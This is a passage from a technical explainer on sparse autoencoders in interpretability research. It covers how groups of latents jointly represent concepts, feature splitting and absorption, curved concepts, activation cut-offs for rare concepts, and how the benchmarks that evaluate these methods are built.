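If the four outer points are instead the concept and (0, 0) is the only non-member, no number of ReLU latents can jointly separate the members from (0, 0), because the members' hull contains it. The same obstacle can arise in a hierarchy. Latents can jointly separate dogs from all other animals only if the dogs' hull contains no other animal. If it does contain one, a wider SAE doesn't help.

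The joint condition is easier to satisfy in real activation spaces than a two-dimensional picture suggests. In hundreds of dimensions, the convex hull of a few thousand well-spread points almost never contains another point from the same distribution. But if separating members from non-members takes a new latent for nearly every non-member, the latents would memorize the dataset without describing the concept.

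### How many latents, and how many concepts

Zhang and colleagues also ask how closely a joint region can fit a concept across the whole space, including areas without data. The joint region of a finite number of ReLU latents can fit a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, apart from a negligible part.

The number of latents needed depends on the dimension. Suppose a concept lies in an $r$-dimensional flat subspace, with $r$ at least 2, and $K$ is a smooth convex region in that subspace. Then some set of at most $m$ latents has an error of at most

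$$e_K + A\, m^{-2/(r-1)}$$

where $e_K$ is the mismatch between the concept and $K$, and $A$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. A circle shows where the rate comes from. A square drawn around a circle of radius 1 has 0.86 of excess area, an octagon has 0.17, and a regular shape with 16 sides has 0.04. In two dimensions, doubling the number of sides eventually divides the excess by four. In 17 dimensions, the exponent is −1/8, so halving the excess takes 256 times as many latents.

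There is also a limit on how many concepts an SAE can keep apart. If each concept has its own set of at most $c$ latents, then an SAE with $M$ latents can represent at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} \binom{M}{j}$$

concepts. With 1,000 latents, this gives 1,000 concepts at one latent each, about 500,000 with up to two and about 167 million with up to three. A million concepts would need a million latents if each had its own, but only 182 if each could use up to three. The count is generous, because different sets of latents can have the same joint region or an empty one. Under TopK, any set of more than $k$ latents has an empty joint region.

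All of these theorems show what *can* exist when the encoder directions and biases are chosen freely, whereas training chooses them to reconstruct activation vectors. In artificial spaces of up to 16 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues built regions by hand whose errors fell at least as fast as the theorem predicts. The errors of trained SAEs also fell quickly at first, but then levelled off.

### Joint regions in trained SAEs

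Zhang and colleagues tested joint regions by ranking an SAE's latents on how well each matched a concept, then measuring the F1 of the region where the top $N$ all fired. In their eight-cluster test, the F1 for the surrounded cluster rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with one TopK latent to 0.958 with three.

Using several latents also helped with the easy cluster at the edge, where training had placed the boundaries poorly. In the same ReLU SAE, the F1 for this cluster rose from 0.475 with one latent to 0.996 with three.

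These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would do worse. But the ranking may miss the best combination. Two latents that score well alone may exclude the same neighbours, and combining them then adds little.

Joint regions help less when clusters overlap. In a test that also penalized regions for including empty space, five ReLU latents raised the F1 from 0.283 to 0.626 for a cluster that overlapped three others.

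The gains on real data varied. For photographs of tench in Imagenette, five ReLU latents raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. The Yelp scores are low partly because each sentence takes its label from the rating of the whole review, and many sentences in a one-star review could appear in any review.

Whether another latent helps depends on the SAE's sparsity. Requiring another latent to fire can exclude non-members of a concept, but it can also exclude members. If three latents fire independently, all three fire on about 73% of the concept when each fires on 90% of it, but on only about 6% when each fires on 40%. In very sparse SAEs, F1 typically fell as Zhang and colleagues added latents. At intermediate sparsity it rose and then fell, and in dense SAEs it kept rising slowly. The SAE's L0 and the best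 number of latents had a rank correlation of about 0.8. At the same L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer latents, but width made little difference in TopK SAEs.

Joint regions can also pick out concepts that have no latent of their own. When the researchers left tench out of an SAE's training data, combinations of its latents could still partly detect tench. In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting. Both fired on "add", "insert" and "delete", and a short rule described this joint region with an F1 of 0.94. Rules worked well for 31% of the joint regions they examined. Some of the others had no apparent meaning, even where the two latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

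### Why one TopK latent can do the work of several

Among ReLU SAEs, several latents together gave the best score for 13 of the 15 real-world concepts. But a single TopK latent gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15, probably because competing latents add boundaries to its region.

In the five-point example, suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ has a latent whose encoder direction is zero and whose bias is 1, so its score is 1 everywhere. The other four latents score $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. At (0, 0), those four all score 0, so the first latent fires. At each of the other four points, one of those latents scores 2 and fires instead. The first latent therefore fires only on the member, (0, 0), with an F1 of 1, even though its score doesn't depend on the input. Its region is a square, and each of the other latents sets one side. If the latent that scores $x_1$ is deleted, the first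 latent also fires at (2, 0).

The region where several ReLU latents fire together can have the same number of boundaries as the region where a single TopK latent fires. The researcher has to choose which ReLU latents to combine, whereas the competition between TopK latents combines them automatically.

### When any one of several latents may fire

In the example, an input belongs to the concept covering the four outer points if any of four latents fires. These latents have scores $x_1 - 1$, $-x_1 - 1$, $x_2 - 1$ and $-x_2 - 1$, so each fires on one outer point and none fires at (0, 0). Requiring all four to fire would exclude every input.

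Concepts often come to need several latents through feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Each new latent can have high precision for base64 as a whole, but its recall is low.

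Splitting can happen even when the network has a direction for the broad concept, so it isn't evidence that the network lacks that concept. Suppose the vector for every base64 token is the sum of a general base64 direction and one of three specific directions, all perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE could have one general latent and three specific ones, in which case two latents would fire on each token, each with a value of 1. Or it could have only three latents, each pointing along the sum of the general direction and one specific direction, in which case one latent would fire on each token, with a value of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the second uses fewer latents, activates fewer at a time and has a lower L1 penalty (1.41 per token instead of 2). *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* concludes that dictionary learning, the family of methods that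 includes SAEs, can't avoid splitting hierarchies.

A researcher may want the broad latent that is missing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation can split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the language model may use the general category.

Some narrow latents are also hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention two people. A single yes/no property, the order of the names, was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. The review also describes an artificial case in which 1,000 latents with random directions achieved a lower training loss than the best possible pair of latents. With enough directions, the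 loss can fall even if the individual directions mean nothing.

Some evidence suggests that splitting comes from the method and not from the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activation vectors. When the researchers gave this method more components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas it kept growing for transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A stable count makes extensive splitting unlikely, though it doesn't show that each component corresponds to one concept.

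### Curved concepts

Base64 has a few distinct subtypes, but a concept such as temperature varies continuously. Its activation vectors may lie along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains it, or many latents can tile it, each covering a limited part.

In its summary of this work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes three regimes. In *shattering*, each point on the manifold has its own latent. In *compact capture*, all the points share a few latents, which serve as coordinates. In *dilution*, the intermediate case, there are a moderate number of latents, and neighbouring points share some of them.

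The circle of weekdays can illustrate all three. Seven latents shatter it if each fires on one day, and dilute it if each fires on a day and its two neighbours. Compact capture takes four latents rather than two, pointing east, west, north and south, because latent values can't be negative. At most two of the four fire on any day, and together they give the day's exact position. None of the four corresponds to a particular day, so they are hard to label one by one.

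Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with spheres, donut shapes, Möbius strips and other structures. They saw all three regimes as they changed the number of directions available for each reconstruction. They observed dilution in activation vectors from real networks. For example, one latent on a temperature manifold had a label about cold weather and fired at one end, while another had a label about extreme heat and fired at the other. Both labels were reasonable, but neither showed that the two latents belonged to the same scale.

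Goodfire's summary presents selected examples and no figures, so it doesn't show how common dilution is or how much of a typical manifold the latents cover.

### Subspaces in place of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to explain why tiling happens. They suppose that a feature occupies a subspace with $q$ dimensions, and that its vectors have length $t$ and can point anywhere in that subspace. If an SAE may use at most $j$ latents for the feature on any one input, with $j$ smaller than $q$, then reconstructing every vector to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes at least

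$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-j)/j}$$

decoder directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If $j$ is at least $q$, then $q$ directions are enough and the error is zero.

With $q = 2$ and $j = 1$, the argument is about covering a circle with lines through the origin. A line at an angle $\varphi$ to a vector of length $t$ misses it by $t \sin\varphi$. To keep the error within 10% of $t$, every vector must be within about 5.7 degrees of some line, which takes 16 lines. Keeping it within 1% takes 158. The theorem is about whole lines, but a latent covers only half a line, so an SAE would need 32 latents for 10% and 315 for 1%. In three dimensions, the number grows with the square of $t/\varepsilon$.

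An SAE that can use two latents at once needs only four for the same circle. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that training with an L1 penalty nevertheless favours tiling. Consider a vector of length 10, halfway between two perpendicular latents. The two latents reconstruct it with values of 7.07 each, which sum to 14.1. A single latent pointing in the vector's direction needs a value of only 10. The SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by adding latents between the existing ones, and then more between those. By their calculation, adding latents stops helping only when the number of latents is on the order of $(t/\lambda)^{q-1}$.

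They prove that the compact solution isn't the best one when the SAE has spare latents, and that a continuous path leads from it to a lower loss. They also make the stronger claim that training will follow such a path. But the loss can be flat along the first part of the path because the spare latent isn't yet active, so gradient descent may not start along it. The proof is also limited to one feature in isolation. In a real SAE, thousands of features compete for latents, which may be why Bhalla and colleagues saw dilution in real networks rather than the complete shattering that this argument implies.

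Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder), replaces each latent with a block of several encoder and decoder directions. For each input, the encoder computes a small vector of scores for every block. The blocks whose vectors have the largest norms stay active, and the rest output zero. The number of active blocks is fixed, but using several directions within a block doesn't count against this limit, so splitting a feature between blocks has no advantage. A separate penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. In an idealized case with one feature and one active block, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts the whole feature in a single block.

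Unlike a ReLU latent without a bias, a block that fires on a vector $x$ also fires on $-x$, because the encoder has no biases and the two vectors give lists of the same length. The boundaries between blocks' activation regions are generally curved.

Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space. Five kinds of standard SAE spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents, while SASA used one block for each. The standard SAEs had 256 latents and very little to represent, so many latents were free for tiling.

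The most useful comparison on a language model used GPT-2 small, with the same data and training budget for every method. On a test of how well automatic labels fit the latents, SASA scored 0.833, a ReLU SAE 0.710 and BatchTopK 0.840. SASA explained slightly less of the variance than any other method, but it had the least absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples of it. Its advantage is therefore more in how it groups directions than in reconstruction accuracy or ease of labelling.

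One SASA block with six directions fired on days, months, seasons and years, for which earlier work had found 35 separate SAE latents. Within the block, the four categories occupied different areas, and the seasons appeared in their natural cycle. The block can't contain everything GPT-2 represents about these concepts, because capturing 90% of their variance takes 14 dimensions. It also fires on both "Tuesday" and "March", so telling them apart requires looking at the position within the block. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that SASA doesn't provide interpretable coordinates for this.

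### Latents that fire together

Researchers can look for groups among the latents of an existing SAE instead of training a new kind. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents that often fire on the same token. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If one latent fires on 100 tokens, another on 50, and both on 30, the similarity is 30/120, or 0.25. Clarke and colleagues linked latents with high similarity and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

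One group of latents in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A "hub" latent fires in all of these phrases, while others fire in particular ones, such as "some of" or "all of". The "some" latent is stronger than the "all" latent for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". Their relative values place a phrase on a scale from "some" to "all", even though no latent is labeled "many" or "almost all".

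In GPT-2 small, a group for weekdays has one latent for each day and a hub. Within the group, the hub fires along with any day's latent when the day has no space before it. "Friday without a preceding space" is therefore the region where the hub and the "Friday" latent both fire. Nobody could have worked this out from the hub's strongest examples alone, because they make it look like a second "Tuesday" latent.

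Latents in a group can also fire together because the text is ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues found a group for the word "how", with different latents for questions and for statements of degree, such as "how difficult this is". Phrases that could be read either way activated both. Their joint region therefore contains unclear examples of two concepts, unlike the one for "Friday", where the examples clearly show a single concept.

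These case studies may not be typical, because the researchers searched for groups they could interpret. They also found the groups in Gemma-2-2B harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 small.

Groups became smaller and less common as SAEs for GPT-2 small widened from 768 to 49,152 latents. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest that such groups are mainly a feature of small SAEs. A small SAE might represent a red circle with a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, while a larger one could have a single "red circle" latent. If so, the fact that latents fire together less often in a wide SAE doesn't mean that they represent more independent concepts. A single latent may cover a region where two latents fired together in the smaller SAE, with "red" split between "red circle", "red square" and so on.

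### What a group of latents is

Grouping latents by which ones fire together can give different results from grouping them by decoder direction. In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues found a group of latents that fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". They trained a linear probe to detect all ten number words, including "one". The latent for "one" matched the probe's direction better than the latents in the group did, but it rarely fired with them. Similarly, the latent for "May" was missing from a group for months in GPT-2 small.

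Splitting makes this kind of mismatch likely, because latents that divide a concept between them may have similar decoder directions but never fire on the same token, which makes their Jaccard similarity zero. The weekday latents in GPT-2 small each fire on a different day, but they form one group because each fires with the same hub latent. Without a hub, a concept's latents could end up in separate groups.

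Decoder directions can reveal that such latents are related, but a method that groups only similar directions would separate some latents that lie in the same plane. For example, if seven latents point at seven days evenly spaced on a circle, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, while those for Wednesday and Saturday have one of about −0.90.

Goodfire combines both kinds of information. It first groups latents whose firing is statistically dependent, which could in principle include latents that fire together less often than chance. It then examines the subspace that each group's decoder directions span. Goodfire reports finding several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B this way, but does not report how many groups failed to produce one.

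Researchers often call these groups clusters, but they group latents, not inputs. To get a set of inputs from a group, one has to choose a rule for which latents must fire, and different rules can give very different sets. In the weekday group in GPT-2 small, requiring at least one day latent to fire selects mentions of weekdays. Requiring both the Friday latent and the hub to fire selects "Friday" without a preceding space. Requiring all eight latents to fire selects nothing, because no token refers to all seven days.

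## Deciding whether an input belongs to a latent's concept

Testing for a concept with a single latent also requires a rule for which output values count as a yes, because the latent's output is a number.

### Possible rules

The simplest rule is to count any positive activation. This takes no labelled data, because training has already set the boundary.

Another rule counts only activations above a chosen cut-off. Under ReLU, a cut-off keeps the inputs that are at least a certain distance inside the activation region. Under JumpReLU, a cut-off below $\theta_i$ changes nothing, because no activation falls between zero and $\theta_i$. Raising a cut-off can only remove inputs, so it never increases recall. It usually increases precision, unless something other than the concept causes the strongest activations. Accepting more inputs than the trained boundary does requires applying a cut-off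 below the threshold to the pre-activations.

A third rule combines several latents, as in the previous section, and requires either all of them or any one of them to fire.

### Rare concepts

The choice of cut-off matters most when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept applies to 0.1% of tokens, and we compare two cut-offs on a million tokens. The loose cut-off accepts 90% of the concept's tokens and 0.5% of all others, while the strict one accepts 60% and 0.01%.

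| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Members accepted (of 1,000) | 900 | 600 |
| Non-members accepted (of 999,000) | 4,995 | 100 |
| Precision | 15% | 86% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Because there are 999 non-members for every member, a false alarm rate of 0.5% means that about five of every six tokens the loose cut-off accepts are non-members.

A test with equal numbers of members and non-members would hide this. With 1,000 of each, the loose cut-off accepts 900 members and 5 non-members, for a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 95%. The strict cut-off looks worse, with an accuracy of 80%.

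Requiring a second latent to fire as well can work better than either rule. If another latent fires on 90% of members and 1% of non-members, independently of the first, then adding it to the loose rule leaves 810 members and 50 non-members, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 81%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a non-member that activates one latent may well activate a related one.

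### What a trained threshold is for

During training, a JumpReLU threshold settles where firing reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average, over the inputs that score exactly at the threshold. This criterion doesn't include whether those inputs belong to the latent's concept.

Take a latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an input that scores exactly $\theta$. Suppose the other latents already reconstruct everything else. With probability $p$, the input contains the latent's feature at strength $\theta$, and firing removes a squared error of $\theta^2$. Otherwise the score is only interference, and firing adds an error of $\theta^2$. The expected saving is $(2p - 1)\theta^2$. Setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives

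$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\theta^2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, the latent starts to fire when the feature is 75% likely to be present. With $\theta = 5$, it starts at 51%. The formula doesn't account for how much a missed member or a false alarm matters to the person using the latent. Someone who screens text for a rare and dangerous behaviour might want to flag anything above 1%, while someone who collects clean examples might want a threshold of 99%.

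$p$ is the probability that the input contains the *feature*, which may not match the human concept. Zhang and colleagues looked for the latents that track each first letter in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens that start with it. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. The largest group, 55%, fired on nearly all of their letter's tokens (a median recall of 0.97) but on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter, so their precision was roughly a third. Many of the extra tokens have the letter as their second letter. A higher cut-off would help only if the extra tokens activate the latent more weakly than the tokens that do start with the letter.

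### Weak activations, and tests with known answers

In a real network, nobody can check which features an activation vector contains. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore builds artificial vectors from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each vector contains about 34 features, with average strengths between 4 and 5. Most features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only if a more general one does.

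Weak activations are poor evidence because interference alone can produce them. The vectors have an average length of 28, and a vector of that length typically scores about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$, positive or negative, against an unrelated direction of length 1. If a latent reads along its feature's own direction, a score of 1 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the feature is present, while a score of 5 is strong evidence that it is. Even a cut-off of 2.5 would let through about 0.7% of the vectors that lack the feature, a higher false alarm rate than that of the loose cut-off above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used features whose strength varied widely, F1 fell for every kind of SAE, which they attributed to weak occurrences of a feature looking like interference.

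The main experiment used five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0s from 15 to 45. Each latent was matched to the feature closest to its decoder direction, and any positive activation counted as predicting that feature. F1 was then averaged over all latents. Raising the L0 increased recall and reduced precision. The best average F1 at any L0 was about 0.88, well short of a perfect 1. It came from Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested groups of latents, from the first 128 up to the full set, must each reconstruct the input on their own.

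Linear probes trained on the true labels did much better, with a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap is a real limitation of current SAEs. Curved concepts can't be the cause, since every feature here is a direction by design. But besides the labels, the probes had the advantage of tuned cut-offs. The researchers tried 499 cut-offs for each probe and kept the one with the best F1, while the latents always had a cut-off of zero. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a badly aimed encoder direction from the effect of a badly placed cut-off. Tuning each latent's cut-off in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

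(The same probes had an accuracy of 0.9998. For a rare feature, accuracy is close to 1 even for a test that always answers no.)

Standard benchmarks don't settle which inputs belong to a latent's concept either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, trains a small classifier on the values of the best $k$ latents. The classifier can learn its own cut-off for each latent, so a latent isn't penalized for firing far too often. Chanin compared the scores of 35 SAEs with the ground truth on the synthetic data. For single features with $k = 1$, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the decoder directions matched the true features, but only 0.31 with F1. With $k = 16$, the correlation with F1 was −0.22, and almost every SAE scored above 0.99. A high sparse probing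 score shows that a latent's values carry information about a concept, but not that the latent fires on the right inputs.

Another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes latents and measures whether this damages the classifier for one class but not the classifiers for related classes. At its usual setting, its rank correlation with F1 was −0.69, so SAEs whose latents were better classifiers tended to score worse. Chanin advises against using it.

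### Absorption

Interference mostly causes false alarms. Absorption causes misses, and on tokens that look like obvious members of the concept.

*A is for Absorption*, which first described feature absorption, used prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with another word, whose first letter the model has to supply. It trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at that last word's token, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2.

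One of these SAEs has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the "starts with S" latent usually does.

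To check that the model uses this first-letter information, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other 25. On the word "short", the "short" latent had a far larger effect than any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from this latent before setting it to zero. The model therefore relied on information about the first letter even though the latent that appears to represent it did not fire.

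To see why training would produce this, the researchers built a toy version with four perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that feature 0 (say, "starts with S") occurred on 25% of inputs and feature 1 (say, "short") on 5%, always together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features.

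Training rewards absorption, like splitting, because it gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer active latents. If each of the two latents fired whenever its feature was present, together they would fire 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 times per input on average. With absorption, they fire 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 times.

A flat boundary is enough to produce the hole. If the two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the general latent has encoder direction (1, −1) and no bias, it scores 1 on an input with only feature 0 and 0 on an input with both, so it does not fire on "short". Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so someone who inspected only the decoder would see a perfect "starts with S" latent.

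In the toy example, absorption adds no reconstruction error because the feature strengths never vary. If the strength of "starts with S" varied independently of the strength of "short", one latent with a fixed mixture of the two would reconstruct some inputs badly, and absorption would lower the total loss only if the gain in sparsity outweighed that error.

To measure absorption, the researchers first identify all the latents that together track a letter, so that an ordinary split, such as one between capital and lowercase L, doesn't count as absorption. They then look for tokens on which none of these latents fire but the probe is right. A token counts as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe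 gets right.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measured rate probably understates absorption because it ignores tokens that several latents absorb jointly and tokens on which the main latent fires weakly. It also depends on cut-offs they chose by inspecting the data. The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has moved the letter information to another token.

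Tuning L0 didn't remove the trade-off between precision and recall. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. No latent performed as well as the probes.

### Is absorption about hierarchies?

In the toy example, the absorbing latent stands for a special case of the general concept. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this holds in their 36 SAEs and concluded that it does not. They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the SAEs, and none was nested under the latent it absorbed from. For 99.99% of them, neither latent was nested under the other. (They count a latent as nested if the other latent fires on at least 70% of its tokens.)

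This figure is weaker evidence against the hierarchical account than it looks, because that account predicts the same result when absorption is strong. In the toy example, "short" is strictly a special case of "starts with S", but the two latents never fire together because absorption stops the general latent from firing on "short". This test would therefore not count them as nested.

A better test is to check whether the tokens that activate the absorbing latents start with the letter, which can be determined from spelling. About half don't. In one TopK SAE, for example, the main latent for S has a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, and misses 682 of the letter's test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and a single latent absorbs 306. That latent fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController" and "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. "Starts with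 S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

The sparsity argument still applies to concepts that merely overlap, though with a condition. Suppose a share $q$ of the specific latent's tokens also has the general feature, at strength 1. If the general latent fires on those tokens, it costs an extra penalty of $q\lambda$ per token on average. If it stays silent, the specific latent can include some of the general direction in its decoder direction. The best amount to include is $q$, which is too little on members and too much on the rest, and leaves an average squared error of $q(1 - q)$. Absorption is therefore cheaper when

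$$1 - q < \lambda$$

For a true special case, $q$ is 1 and any penalty is enough. For the "st" latent, $q$ is 0.56 and the penalty has to exceed 0.44. A stronger penalty therefore favors absorption even when the overlap is looser, which fits the finding that sparser SAEs have more absorption. TopK has no $\lambda$, but its limit of $k$ active latents creates a similar pressure, because each active latent takes a place that another could use.

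The hierarchical account explains why silencing a general latent benefits an SAE, and when it has no downside. Zhang and colleagues describe which latents do the absorbing in practice. Most stand for words or word stems, often together with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Repairing the latent for a letter would therefore require finding dozens of others.

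As L0 increases across SAEs, the share of a specific latent's tokens on which the general latent also fires rises from 41% to 91% and then to 99%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a passage from absorption to nesting to polysemanticity. At low L0, the general latent does not fire on much of the specific concept. At a higher L0 it does, as expected from the hierarchy, and at the highest it also fires on unrelated concepts, which matches the low precision of first-letter latents at high L0. Allowing more active latents therefore reduces missed firings but eventually adds false ones.

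Absorption doesn't explain most misses either. Across all 36 SAEs, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed were absorbed. Some ReLU SAEs with a low L0 have no latent for the letter at all. In other cases, the model encodes the letter only weakly. For instance, the latent for B misses many Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". The probe classified 84 of these verbs correctly, but only one was absorbed.

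### Outranked latents

TopK can silence a latent that has a positive score, which may lower the latent's recall or raise its precision. Suppose a latent has a positive score on 900 of a concept's 1,000 members and on 5,000 non-members. If it fired on all of these, it would make 5,100 errors (100 misses and 5,000 false alarms). If TopK silences it on 200 of those members and 4,800 of those non-members, it makes only 500 errors (300 misses and 200 false alarms). But if the concept's members tend to have many other strong features, TopK may silence the latent mostly on members.

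Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in absorption, where a more specific latent fires on a token and the letter's latent doesn't. In TopK SAEs with $k = 20$, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. On those tokens, the encoder had detected the letter, and the latent didn't fire only because its score ranked below the top 20. Absorption under TopK can therefore occur without a tilted encoder direction like the (1, −1) in the toy example.

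These latents ranked far below the cutoff. With $k$ at 80 or more, their median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger $k$ would not usually bring them back.

A cut-off on the score, chosen with labelled data, would be safer than ignoring the ranking and counting any positive score as membership. Counting every positive score would recover many of these misses, but if random latents score above zero on 2–12% of tokens, it would probably also add far too many false alarms for a rare concept. Even in ReLU SAEs, where the letter's latent doesn't fire on these tokens because its score is zero or below, that score still ranked in the top 0.3–3% of all latents, so the order of the scores contains information about membership that the on/off pattern loses.

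### What a one-step encoder misses

An SAE's encoder scores every latent in a single step, whereas an ideal method would search for the combination of latents that best reconstructs the input. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder replaces a separate search for each input with one calculation learned in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) on the theoretical limits of such encoders.

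An invented example shows how the gap affects membership. Three latents have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), which the encoder and decoder share. An input contains the first feature at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.9, so $x = (1, 0.9, 0)$. The scores are 1, 0.9 and 1.14. With $k = 2$, latents 1 and 3 fire. A full search would choose latents 1 and 2, which reconstruct the input exactly, so the one-step encoder produces a false alarm on latent 3 and a miss on latent 2.

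With only three latents, training could fix this by making each encoder direction perpendicular to the other two decoder directions. With more latents than dimensions, that is impossible, so the encoder has to rely on sparsity to keep the errors small.

A more elaborate encoder isn't guaranteed to help. Matching pursuit picks the highest-scoring latent, subtracts its contribution from the input, scores the remainder, and repeats. In the example, it picks latent 3 first, then latent 1, making the same mistake. In SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than any other kind but had poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their F1 fell. They attribute this to the method using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction, without finding the features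 themselves. Because matching pursuit is greedy, these results don't show how a full search would perform.

### When a latent is silent

In the million-token example, the loose cut-off rejects 994,105 tokens, of which 100 belong to the concept. A rejected token has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging, down from 1 in 1,000 before applying the cut-off. Rejection is good evidence that a token picked at random lacks the concept, but mostly because the concept is rare.

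People rarely ask about random tokens. If someone already thinks a token is 50% likely to belong, then with the same error rates, seeing that the latent doesn't fire lowers this to about 9%. That calculation assumes that misses are spread evenly over the concept, which absorption makes false. A latent with 90% recall overall may have zero recall on "short". For that word, the latent not firing leaves the probability at 50%, and testing more examples of "short" would give the same result every time.

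A latent's failure to fire also doesn't show that the network lacks the information. On "short", the model encoded the first letter and used it. To find such cases, one can check whether the latent's pre-activation is unusually high for a latent that didn't fire, or whether another active latent has a decoder direction that overlaps with the concept's. With labelled examples, one can also train a linear probe on the activation vectors, which doesn't depend on which latents the SAE learned. If the probe doesn't detect the concept either, it is more plausible that the network doesn't represent it on that input, at least not as a direction that a linear probe can find.

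## Explaining a latent from the inputs that activate it

A trained SAE has thousands of unlabeled latents. To find out what one stands for, researchers have to examine the inputs that activate it and look for a concept that fits them.

### The usual procedure

Researchers run a language model over a large collection of text and save the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. A person or a second language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. Another model, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new passages. The latent's interpretability score measures how well these predictions match its actual firing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the procedure to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it for individual neurons in 2023.

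The judge's task depends on the scoring method. In simulation, the judge predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, it decides which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

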